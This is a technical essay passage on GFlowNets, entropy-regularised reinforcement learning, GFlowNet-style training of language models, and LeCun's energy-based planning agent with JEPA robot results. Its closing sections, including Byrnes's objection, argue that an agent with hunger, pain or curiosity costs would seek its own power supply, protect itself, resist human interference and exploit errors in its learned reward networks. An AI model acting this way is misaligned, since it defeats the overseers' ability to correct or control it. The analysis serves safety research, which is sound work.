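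The reward R(x) is a positive number for each finished object x. The target probability of x is R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. This is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −ln R(x) and temperature one. The molecule problem has about 10^16 finished and partial molecules, so nobody can compute Z by adding up the rewards. An older method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one object and repeatedly makes small changes to it. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) points out that these small changes explore large discrete spaces inefficiently. A GFlowNet builds every object from scratch and uses what it has learned from earlier objects to choose the steps.

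### Flows through a construction graph

The designer first defines a graph of partly built objects. The graph starts with an empty object, and each arrow either adds a component or marks the object as finished. No arrow removes a component, so the graph has no cycles. Many objects can be reached by several routes, because the same components can be added in different orders.

Suppose the objects are the non-empty sets made from two items, a and b. The rewards are 1 for {a}, 1 for {b} and 2 for {a,b}, so Z is 4 and the target probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Starting from the empty set, the builder adds a or b. It can then stop or add the other item, after which it must stop.

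Now imagine water entering the graph at the empty set and leaving at the finished sets, with no leaks on the way. If the amount leaving at each finished set equals its reward, a drop of water comes out at x with probability R(x)/Z, which is the target. The flow F(s) is the amount passing through state s, and F(s→s′) is the amount passing along the arrow from s to s′. Two policies follow from these flows:

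P_F(s′ | s) = F(s→s′) / F(s),

P_B(s | s′) = F(s→s′) / F(s′).

The forward policy P_F gives the probability of each next step, and the GFlowNet builds objects by sampling from it. The backward policy P_B gives the fraction of a state's flow that came from each of its possible predecessors.

The rewards alone do not determine the flows, because the two units of water that reach {a,b} could come through {a}, through {b}, or through both. The backward policy sets the split. If it is uniform, one unit comes from {a} and one from {b}. Another unit ends at {a} as a finished set, so 2 units reach {a} and, by symmetry, 2 reach {b}. The flow at the start is therefore 4, which equals Z.

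Dividing the flows gives the forward policy. It adds a first with probability 2/4 = 1/2, and b first with the same probability. After the first item, half of the water stops and half continues, so the policy stops with probability 1/2. It therefore produces {a} with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and likewise {b}. It produces {a,b} with probability 1/4 by each of the two routes, or 1/2 in total.

A different backward policy changes the routes to each set but not the probability of ending there. If all the flow into {a,b} came through {a}, the forward policy would go to {a} with probability 3/4 and from there to {a,b} with probability 2/3. The set {a,b} would still have probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

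### The trajectory balance loss

He and colleagues call this backward calculation flow iteration. It visits every state, which is impossible with 10^16 of them, so in practice a neural network represents the policies and learns from sampled routes. The most widely used training loss is trajectory balance. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, write it for a complete route τ that ends in object x as

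L(τ) = [ln( Z · ∏ P_F(s′ | s) / (R(x) · ∏ P_B(s | s′)) )]²,

where each product runs over the steps of the route. Z is here a learned estimate of the total flow. Multiplied by the forward probabilities, it gives the amount of water that the current policy sends along this route. The reward multiplied by the backward probabilities gives the amount that ought to go there. The loss is zero when the two agree.

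If the forward and backward flows agree on every route, the sampler draws each x exactly in proportion to its reward. Each route to x then has probability R(x)/Z times the product of its backward probabilities. These products sum to one over all routes to x, because the backward probabilities define a distribution over those routes. The total probability of x is therefore R(x)/Z.

Suppose a half-trained model has the right Z and chooses its first item correctly, with probability 0.5 for each, but adds a second item with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. For the route that adds a and then b, the forward side is 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the backward side is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the loss is (ln 1.6)² ≈ 0.22. For the route that stops at {a}, the two sides are 0.4 and 1, and the loss is 0.84. Training lowers the probability of the overused first route and raises that of the underused second one.

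The routes don't have to come from the current policy. Designers often mix in random steps so that the model also learns about regions it would rarely visit. Many comparisons include the related losses detailed balance, which applies the same check to a single step, and subtrajectory balance, which applies it to any stretch of a route.

### The link with entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

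Ordinary reinforcement learning would solve the two-item problem by always building {a,b}, because that yields an average reward of 2, while the GFlowNet's average is 1.5. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning is a closer relative. It maximises

(expected total reward) + λ · (expected sum of the entropies of the policy's choices),

where λ plays the part of the temperature in the free energy formula, so the best policy again spreads its choices.

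If the agent receives a reward of ln R(x) at the end of each route and λ is set to one, the optimal policy gives every *route* a probability proportional to exp(ln R(x)) = R(x). An object's probability is then proportional to R(x) times the number of routes to it, which is not the GFlowNet's distribution. In the example, {a} and {b} each have one route of weight 1, and {a,b} has two routes of weight 2. The weights sum to 6, so the policy produces {a,b} with probability 4/6, while a GFlowNet would produce it with probability 2/4.

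| Method | {a} | {b} | {a,b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Entropy-regularised, uncorrected | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Reward maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In general, the uncorrected agent samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. This bias is also relevant to whether samplers seek power. It can be enormous for large objects, since ten components that can be added in any order give more than 3.6 million possible sequences. The bias disappears when all objects have the same number of routes. The inventors of GFlowNets knew about it, and in 2023 they concluded that the two methods coincide only when the graph is a tree, with one route to each object.

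Tiapkin and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong and that changing the reward is enough to remove the bias. The agent still receives ln R(x) at the end, but it also receives ln P_B(s | s′), which is zero or negative, for every step from s to s′. In the example, the steps from {a} and {b} to {a,b} each earn ln(1/2). Each route to {a,b} then has weight 2 × 1/2 = 1, so all four routes have the same weight, and the sets come out with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

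Their theorem covers any acyclic construction graph with a fixed backward policy. With λ = 1 and the corrected reward, the optimal policy of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy. The value that the optimal agent places on a state is the logarithm of the flow through it. They also proved that the score of any policy, optimal or not, is

ln Z − KL(q‖p),

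where q is the policy's distribution over routes and p is the target distribution over routes. This is the free energy formula with its sign reversed and the temperature set to one. The sampler in the example scores ln 4, or 1.386. A policy that always builds {a,b}, in random order, scores only 0.693, although its average reward is higher. The GFlowNet's policy does maximise something, but that quantity depends on how varied the policy's choices are as well as on the rewards it collects.

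Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) extended the result in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*. They showed that only the total correction along a route matters, so a designer can spread it over the steps in different ways and can also reward partly built objects. They also showed that the trajectory balance loss is the same, up to a constant factor, as the loss used in path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2017, four years before the first GFlowNet.

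To check this, they trained both to reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic sequences, with higher rewards for trees that require fewer mutations. On six datasets, they measured the correlation between the trees' log-probabilities and their rewards. The two methods come from different research traditions, but their correlations differed by at most 0.04. Switching to another GFlowNet loss, detailed balance, made a larger difference, raising the correlation on one dataset from 0.58 to 0.86.

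Another method, by He and colleagues, produces the same sampler without an entropy bonus or any maximisation. It rescales the rewards according to the number of options along each route, computes the average reward that a purely random policy would collect from each state, and derives the flows from those averages. This works on every tree, and on other graphs under additional conditions. Maximising one quantity and estimating another can therefore produce the same behaviour, so knowing how an agent was trained does not settle what kind of agent it is.

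### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorem assumes that the backward policy stays fixed, but many GFlowNets learn it during training. The extra rewards are logarithms of backward probabilities, so in these cases they change throughout training and the agent has no stable reward to maximise. Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest treating training as a game in which one player chooses the rewards and the other responds with a policy. The limitation mainly affects training, because once the backward policy stops changing, a sampler with zero loss is again the optimal policy for the rewards that the backward policy defines.

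Randomness in the environment is a more serious obstacle to applying the result to agents. The theorem requires every step to have a predictable effect, as adding an item to a set does. Deleu and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to guarantee that a suitable policy exists when steps have random results and objects can be reached by several routes. For example, if a fair coin toss alone decides between two outcomes, no policy can make them occur in a ratio of three to one.

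This restriction matters little for designing molecules or for sampling hypotheses from a Bayesian posterior, a use relevant to predictors that do not act. In both cases, the designer invents the graph and can make its steps deterministic. A robot cannot make its surroundings deterministic. Most GFlowNets are also not agents with preferences about the world, since they assemble an object in a workspace and stop.

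### Raising the reward to a power

A GFlowNet's designer can sharpen its choices by training on R(x)^β in place of R(x). The number β is an inverse temperature, because R^β equals exp(β ln R). In the two-item example, the probability of the best set rises quickly:

| β | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of {a,b} | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.992 |

As with any Boltzmann distribution, lowering the temperature (raising β) turns the sampler into a maximiser, but how large β has to be depends on how many objects score nearly as well as the best one. Suppose one object has reward 2 and a million others have reward 1. At β = 10, the best object is 1,024 times as likely as any single rival, but the sampler picks it only about once in a thousand attempts. At β = 20, it picks the best object slightly more than half the time.

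Lowering the entropy weight λ in the reinforcement learning version can fail to sharpen the distribution, as Tiapkin and colleagues warn. Halving λ squares the backward probabilities as well as the reward. In the example, each route to {a,b} still has weight (2 × 1/2)² = 1, and the probability of {a,b} stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 2/3. To get the sharper distribution, the designer must also multiply the backward rewards by λ.

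### Experiments on grids and molecules

The 2021 work introduced two tests that researchers still use. In the grid test, the model starts in one corner of a grid with two or more dimensions. At each step it increases one coordinate by one or stops. The rewards peak near the corners, with wide stretches of very low reward between them, so a model that finds one peak can miss the others. The grids are small enough for researchers to compute the true distribution and measure how far the model's distribution is from it. In the molecule test, the model joins building blocks into molecules that should bind to the protein soluble epoxide hydrolase. It has between 100 and 2,000 options at each step, and a separate neural network predicts the binding score.

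The original comparison included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It did badly, collapsing onto a few high-reward objects. Later work traced this result to the set-up, although it had seemed to show that reinforcement learning was unsuited to sampling. Tiapkin and colleagues report that the PPO agent had an entropy weight below one and no backward rewards. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, describe it as having no entropy term, in which case its optimum is to produce only the object with the highest reward. The two accounts differ, but under both, PPO was trained towards the wrong distribution.

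Tiapkin and colleagues used the corrected reward to train samplers with Munchausen DQN, an existing algorithm that learns the value of each action. On grids of two and four dimensions, Munchausen DQN approached the true distribution faster than the three main GFlowNet losses when all of them used a uniform backward policy. When the GFlowNets learned their backward policies, subtrajectory balance sometimes did better. On molecules, Munchausen DQN matched the target distribution better than trajectory balance and detailed balance, and about as well as subtrajectory balance. It also found more distinct high-scoring molecules than all three. The molecule tests used values of β between 4 and 16. At 16, doubling the reward makes an object 65,536 times as likely, so these samplers found varied molecules while already strongly biased towards high scores.

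Zykova-Myzina and colleagues returned to PPO, supplying the backward rewards, fixing the entropy weight at one, and adding a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The penalty accounts for changes in the entropy bonus as the policy changes. They tested this version on grids, short DNA sequences and two ways of building small molecules, among other problems. On most of these, it came closer to the target distribution, or got there sooner, than the established GFlowNet losses. Only one other method performed as well on the DNA and text-encoded molecule tasks, and it failed on the grid.

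They also removed the new parts one at a time. PPO normally reuses each batch of data for several rounds of updates. With four rounds, dropping the KL penalty made little difference, but with 16 or 32, the sampler stalled further from the target. Removing PPO's usual limit on the size of updates did more harm, and training failed with 16 or 32 rounds. The comparison uses only a few runs per method, though the ablation results agree with the derivation's predictions.

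These experiments undermine the idea that a GFlowNet avoids maximisation because of its architecture. The same network, trained by nearly the same algorithm, samples or maximises depending on a few terms in the objective, and deleting the entropy term would make it a maximiser.

### Language-model reasoning

Researchers have also used GFlowNet methods to train language models. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists earlier applications, including filling gaps in text, solving mathematical puzzles and writing varied prompts for image generators. The methods are again attractive because they produce varied outputs. Reinforcement learning can push a model towards a single style of solution, which hurts it on problems where that style fails.

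Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to mathematics and programming. A language model writes a text from left to right, so each answer has exactly one route and the backward policy drops out of the loss. In their version, a small additional network estimates ln Z for each question. The target distribution is

(probability under the original model) × exp(β · reward) / Z,

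which keeps the trained model from drifting into text that the original would never have produced.

The FlowRL experiments compared the method with PPO and GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The mathematics tests used two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. With the larger model, FlowRL reached 48.4 percent, against 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO. With the smaller one, it reached 35.6 percent, against 32.0 for PPO and 32.5 for GRPO. FlowRL's gains with the larger model were greatest on three of the benchmarks, but PPO beat it on the 2024 AIME competition and both algorithms beat it on the AMC. The programming tests used a different model with 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. FlowRL raised its rating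 on Codeforces, a competition site, to 1,549, compared with 1,403 for PPO and 1,314 for GRPO.

A separate language model rated how much the solutions to AIME problems differed from one another, and FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's. The variety comes from the many different right answers, which all earn the same reward. Between right and wrong answers, the target is practically that of a maximiser. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15 and rescale the rewards within each group of eight answers. If half of a group is right, the rewards are about +1 and −1, and the target multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^30, or about ten trillion. They also divide log-probabilities by the length of the answer, which makes the distribution at zero loss sharper still.

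The "reward-maximising" rivals are also more similar to this approach than their label suggests. GRPO, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, penalises moving away from the original model. The policy that maximises average reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the original has exactly the form shown above, with β = 1/λ. The two approaches can therefore target the same family of distributions, but they differ in temperature and in how they train the policy.

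Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that the learned estimate of ln Z, a central part of FlowRL, added almost nothing to accuracy. When they replaced it with random numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy went from 35.6 to 36.2 percent. The small network that produces the estimate starts from scratch and has only a few hundred updates to learn a difficult quantity, so it behaves much like noise. The network also destabilised training. In 55 of 421 steps, the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update, exceeded a million, whereas GRPO's stayed in single figures.

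Their replacement needs no extra network. The model has already written a group of answers to each question, and each answer implies a value of ln Z that would make its own loss zero. The method, GFlowRL, averages these values. This resembles the group average in GRPO, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
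|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 81.3 | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 |

GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO shrinks from 8.4 points on the smallest model to about one point on the largest, where there was less room to improve. On the largest model, GFlowRL reached its result in 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, so it might have improved further with more training.

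It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from matching a distribution. The random-number test implies that FlowRL scored well without a working normaliser. On an artificial target with three peaks, FlowRL and its random-number variant both produced nearly uniform samples and missed the peaks. Other details of the training recipes also had large effects. GFlowRL limits the influence of answers whose probability is far from its target, and without that limit it scored 37.0 instead of 40.9. FlowRL fell from 35.6 to 26.7 when Zhu and colleagues removed its correction for answers written by an older version of the model. Each of these drops is larger than FlowRL's lead over GRPO on the same model. The results are good evidence that these recipes improve accuracy and variety, but much weaker evidence that the trained models sample in proportion to reward.

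*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) moves from single answers to an agent that works over several turns. A trainable supervisor with 9 billion parameters chooses skills and actions, and a second model, which is not trained, carries them out. Training aims to make the probability of each sequence of actions proportional to its reward raised to the power β. Replacing this objective with GRPO lowered accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 70.0 to 53.3 percent and the success rate in a simulated online shop from 93.8 to 82.0 percent. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the first gap is five problems, but GRPO also did worse on the other benchmarks in the comparison.

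SkillFlow learns a backward policy even though its graph is a tree. On a tree, each history has a single predecessor, so a true backward policy always assigns it a probability of one. SkillFlow's version instead predicts each action from its result, and is used to identify the decisions that mattered. Removing it cut the AIME score to 53.3 percent. But its probabilities remain in the loss, so at zero loss the agent samples sequences in proportion to the reward term multiplied by the product of those probabilities. Unless that product is the same for every sequence, the agent does not achieve the reward-proportional sampling it was designed for.

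## Energy-based models and LeCun's planning architecture

A GFlowNet turns rewards into probabilities for the objects it builds, whereas energy-based models, as LeCun uses the term, usually don't convert their scores into probabilities. Given an input x, such a model searches for an answer y with a low energy F(x, y), like the photograph labeller described earlier. It can also sample y from the Boltzmann distribution.

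LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the example of a car approaching a fork in the road. Suppose that the two branches lie 2 metres to either side of the centre line, and that y is the car's position a few seconds later. A simple energy for this situation is

F(y) = (y² − 4)²,

which is zero at y = 2 and y = −2 and positive everywhere else. If cars turn left and right equally often, a network trained to output one position with the smallest squared error would answer 0, the average, which is in the middle of the fork. The energy at that point is 16.

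The slope of this energy is 4y(y² − 4). Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it slightly downhill. Here the first guess is y = 1, and each step subtracts 0.03 times the slope.

| Step | y | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 9.000 |
| 1 | 1.360 | 4.624 |
| 2 | 1.711 | 1.151 |
| 3 | 1.931 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 1.994 | 0.001 |

From a starting guess of −1, the same procedure ends near −2. Sampling would return positions near each branch about half the time. In both cases the model can represent two good answers without averaging them.

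### What skipping normalisation saves

*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares energy-based models with ordinary language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores all V tokens in its vocabulary and divides by a sum with V terms, so a text of N tokens requires V × N terms in total. A model that assigns a probability to the whole text at once has to sum over every possible text of that length, which takes V^N terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 100 tokens, the language model needs 5 million terms and the whole-text model needs about 10^470.

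An energy-based model can choose between answers without computing the partition function Z, the sum that normalises their probabilities. At temperature one, answer a is exp(F(b) − F(a)) times as likely as answer b, where F is the energy. Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels out of this ratio and does not affect the slope that gradient descent follows when searching for an answer.

This saving does not make it easy to find a good text among 10^470 candidates. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun acknowledges that most interesting search problems are intractable. He wants machines to search a continuous space of abstract representations, where slopes can guide the search, instead of a space of words.

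In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) also argued for scoring whole answers on the grounds that errors accumulate when a model commits to one token after another. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, a text of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, that probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and 0.004 percent for 1,000. Miranda accepts the algebra but not the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. A model that checks its work and backtracks violates the last assumption. Miranda also points out that long runs by language-model agents had become routine by 2026, which counts heavily against the argument as a prediction.

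Miranda plans to convert existing language models into energy-based ones, since training from scratch would throw away what they have learned. He cites earlier work including *Energy-Based Transformers* (2025) by Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, which applies the energy-based approach to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### Two ways to train the energy

Training has to lower the energy of the correct pairs and keep the energy of all other pairs high. The second requirement is the difficult one. A network can easily meet the first by giving every pair the same low energy, a failure LeCun calls collapse. He divides the methods for preventing it into contrastive and regularised methods.

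A contrastive method shows the network a correct answer y together with a wrong one, ŷ, and pushes their energies apart. One of the losses LeCun lists is

L = max(0, F(x, y) − F(x, ŷ) + μ‖y − ŷ‖²),

where μ sets how large the gap must be. At the fork, let the correct answer be 2 and the wrong one 0, with μ = 0.25. If an untrained network gives them energies of 1 and 0.5, the loss is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5. It reaches zero once the wrong answer's energy is at least 1 higher than the correct one's.

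The weakness of this method is that it raises the energy only where somebody has placed a wrong answer. Ten wrong answers may cover a line well enough, but covering a 20-dimensional space equally densely would take 10^20. LeCun therefore prefers regularised methods, which need no wrong answers because they limit how much of the space of answers can have low energy. For example, a model that can make only two predictions for each input has at most two points of zero energy, which is enough for the fork.

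ReduNet, the fourth design on Leventov's list, is related to these methods. Its layers increase a quantity called rate reduction, which compares the space that all the representations take up with the space that each class takes up. Increasing it moves the classes apart and packs each one more tightly. LeCun includes methods based on this principle among those that prevent collapse by keeping representations informative. ReduNet turns an input, such as an image, into a representation that a classifier can use. It doesn't choose actions or have preferences about how the world turns out, so it is not an agent and can't be an example of an agent without a utility.

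### Predicting representations

A joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is the kind of energy-based model that LeCun wants to use as a world model. One encoder turns the present observation x into a representation s_x, and another turns the future observation y into s_y. A predictor then tries to produce s_y from s_x. The energy is the prediction error,

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)),

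where D is a measure of distance and z is a latent variable that stands for whatever the present does not reveal, such as which branch the car will take. The system tries different values of z and keeps the one with the lowest energy. LeCun notes that the result is technically a "zero-temperature free energy", meaning the free energy without its entropy term.

The advantage over predicting video directly is that the encoder can discard details. Nobody can predict how every leaf beside the road will move, and a planner doesn't need to know. But this freedom also makes collapse easy. If both encoders output the same constant for every input, the prediction error is always zero and the model has learned nothing. The model can also fail if z is large enough to hold the whole answer, because the predictor can then copy z and ignore the present.

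LeCun therefore sets four requirements. The representations s_x and s_y should each keep as much information as possible about their inputs, s_y should be predictable from s_x, and z should carry little information. VICReg, one method for keeping the representations informative, penalises any component that varies too little across a batch of training examples, which rules out constant outputs. It also penalises correlation between components, which stops them from all carrying the same information.

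### The agent built around the world model

LeCun's 2022 proposal surrounds the world model with other modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. An actor proposes actions. A configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. The cost module assigns each state s a number that LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort:

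C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s).

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and training cannot change. LeCun's examples include pain, hunger, low curiosity and the absence of human company. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The TC terms make up the critic, a network that learns from states and costs stored in memory to predict future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

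To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module adds up the costs of those states, and the actor revises the sequence to reduce the total. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it for decades. LeCun's agent differs by learning its world model and part of its cost.

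The critic can change an agent's plan by estimating costs beyond the steps the agent can look ahead. Suppose a delivery robot has a low battery and can look only two steps ahead. Its intrinsic cost is 1 per step if it keeps delivering and 2 per step if it goes to recharge, because parcels have to wait. The totals are 2 and 4, so it keeps delivering. If the critic estimates the costs beyond the second step as 10 with an empty battery and 3 with a full one, the totals become 12 and 7, and the robot recharges.

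The agent can also act without planning. After it has planned many times, it can train a policy network to imitate the results. The policy then produces actions directly from the perceived state, without the agent consulting its cost first. LeCun compares planning and acting from the policy to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast thinking.

LeCun uses "energy" for two things, which probably explains why his design is on Leventov's list. The JEPA's energy measures whether a predicted future fits the present, not how desirable that future is. The cost module's energy measures how bad a state is for the agent. When the future is uncertain, LeCun proposes sampling the latent variables to obtain several predictions and choosing the actions with the lowest average cost, perhaps with an added penalty for variance. The agent samples only the predictions and still chooses its actions by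 minimisation. Without the variance penalty, this is expected utility maximisation, with utility defined as negative cost.

LeCun's design is energy-based, but as an agent it still minimises a cost that depends on the state of the world. LeCun describes this cost as a negative reward. In reinforcement learning, he says, the environment usually supplies the reward as an unknown function, whereas his agent contains its cost function and can follow its slope. The agent therefore needs fewer trials in the real world, but it has the same kind of preference as an agent that maximises reward. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post that goes through the modules one by one, also treats the costs as mathematically equivalent to rewards.

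A commenter on that post pointed out that the configurator can change the weights, so the agent may not minimise the same cost from one day to the next, whereas a consistent utility maximiser would. Another commenter replied that the agent still calculates expected values with whatever cost it has at the time. The reply seems right for any single plan, and a long plan leaves plenty of time to acquire resources.

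### Planning on real robots

Nobody has published test results for the complete agent, but several groups have built the part that plans with a JEPA. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting the representations of hidden parts of each clip. To prevent collapse, they computed the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. LeCun had listed this technique but said that researchers don't completely understand why it works.

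They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot arm's actions change the scene. This took less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts, with no rewards or task labels. To give the arm a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner minimises

‖predicted representation after the actions − representation of the goal photograph‖₁,

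which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two. It samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats this several times. The arm then carries out the first action and the planner starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tests, it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the target. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they had to supply three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. The planner worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. People therefore set the subgoals, a job that LeCun assigns to the configurator, though he had left open how it could learn to do this. The agent also had no drives or critic, and its cost function measured only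 the distance to a picture that a person had chosen.

Planning is much faster when a model predicts representations instead of video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC is still slow for a robot at that speed.

Later systems have improved the representations, the predictor or the scoring of plans. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects. It succeeded 86.1 percent of the time on four families of robot-arm tasks, while V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of the original, succeeded 35.2 percent of the time. On tasks that involved placing an object, Slot-JEPA succeeded 76.7 percent of the time and V-JEPA 2.1 never did. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 the new predictor, without changing its representation or goal distance,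 raised its overall success rate to 58.3 percent, so much of the gain came from better prediction of what actions do.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) removed the intermediate photographs and gave its planner only the final goal image for three tasks on a physical robot. Models of every size succeeded at least some of the time. Larger models generally did better, and success rates fell as the tasks became more complex.

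*D-JEPA* (2026) focused on choosing between candidate actions. On two physical robot tasks, success rose from 64 to 81 percent with the same V-JEPA 2-AC planner. In seven simulated or recorded driving scenes selected for the test, the average driving score rose from 57.4 to 95.3 when both versions chose from the same candidates. The driving candidates therefore already included good plans, but the original scoring had ranked worse ones above them.

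These success rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested visual planners on tasks in which a robot hand had to reach a position or move an object, and used a robot that stood still as a baseline. The motionless robot scored 69 for full success. V-JEPA 2-AC scored 80 without further training and 84 after adaptation to the tasks, and a known solution scored 90. Without adaptation, the planner closed about half the gap between standing still and the known solution, and adaptation raised this to about 70 percent. After adaptation, five ways of searching for or selecting a plan all scored 83 or 84, so a better search would probably have helped little.

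LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In the 2026 conversation with James Manyika, he still describes planning as specifying a target state and using optimisation to find the actions that lead to it. The approach has become more practical since 2022, but it still minimises a cost function.

### Can a bounded cost run away?

LeCun has argued that minimising a cost is safer than maximising a utility. The forum post *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs* reproduces a tweet in which he mocked the fear that a utility maximiser must diverge. He wrote that engineers design machines that minimise costs, and that costs have a lower bound at zero, so minimising them cannot cause divergence unless the designer is "really stupid".

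An agent whose utility has no upper limit might stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A cost that cannot fall below zero rules out such payoffs, because no outcome is better than zero. LeCun is correct in the ordinary engineering sense of divergence, in which a number grows without limit.

But the bound comes from the cost function, not from the choice to minimise. A utility function with a maximum of zero has the same property. LeCun's 2022 design does not guarantee a bound at zero, since it lets pleasure produce negative intrinsic energy. More importantly, a bounded cost does not limit what the agent does to reduce it. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips could have a cost of 0 for success and 1 for failure, and it would still never stop checking that it had succeeded.

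A perfect score does not show that an agent is doing what its designers intended if the cost measures the wrong thing, such as the register in Omohundro's chess robot instead of the games it wins. According to the forum post, real agents will rarely reach zero on every term, because goals conflict and resources are limited. When such an agent works backwards from its costs to find actions that would reduce them, it finds the same useful means as an agent that starts from a utility.

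LeCun also relies on guardrails. In his 2024 slides, these are fixed cost terms that apply to every state in a plan, and the agent minimises them together with the task cost. How well they protect depends on details he leaves open. If a guardrail is one term in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. For example, if entering a forbidden area adds 100 to the guardrail cost but lowers the task cost by 150, the planner enters. A hard constraint would prevent this if the agent recognised the forbidden area. The configurator could also switch off a guardrail by setting its weight to zero. LeCun warns that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control.

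### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost would probably produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

Some of the suggested cost terms directly give the agent a reason to guard against human interference. If it has a cost for hunger, meaning a low battery, and expects that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. A cost for pain gives it a reason to prevent people from hurting it, and a curiosity term gives it a reason to make sure that nobody can deny it new experiences. These terms make the problem worse than in Omohundro's chess example, where survival mattered only as a means of winning games, because an agent with a cost for damage has a reason to protect itself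 even when it has no task.

Byrnes argues that removing the three terms would not be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn, and ordinary goals such as designing a better solar cell also give it reasons to seek control. Treating the agent well would not solve the problem either, because an agent with no built-in concern for people might cooperate only while doing so served its other goals.

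LeCun's answer is to include social terms in the cost, such as one that is low when the agent sees happy people. He does not explain how to write these terms, so Byrnes suggests a plausible method. People rate video frames for whether humans nearby are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designer then freezes the network and installs it in the cost module. An agent with this module might find that people strapped to beds and kept on heroin give it a very low cost, provided they keep praising it.

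Both learned networks can be wrong, the frozen one about scenes unlike those people rated and the critic about plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes's main point is that planning selects for such mistakes. If a planner considers a million plans and the critic badly underestimates the cost of one, the planner is likely to choose that one. In one of his examples, the agent edits videos until it finds strange textures that make the frozen network output an extremely high happiness rating.

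The robot results give this argument some small-scale support. *D-JEPA*'s gains came from correcting scores that had favoured worse actions. Those errors led to a dropped object or a poor driving score. The results show planners acting on errors in a learned energy, which is the mechanism Byrnes describes, but they do not show that a more capable agent would seek power.

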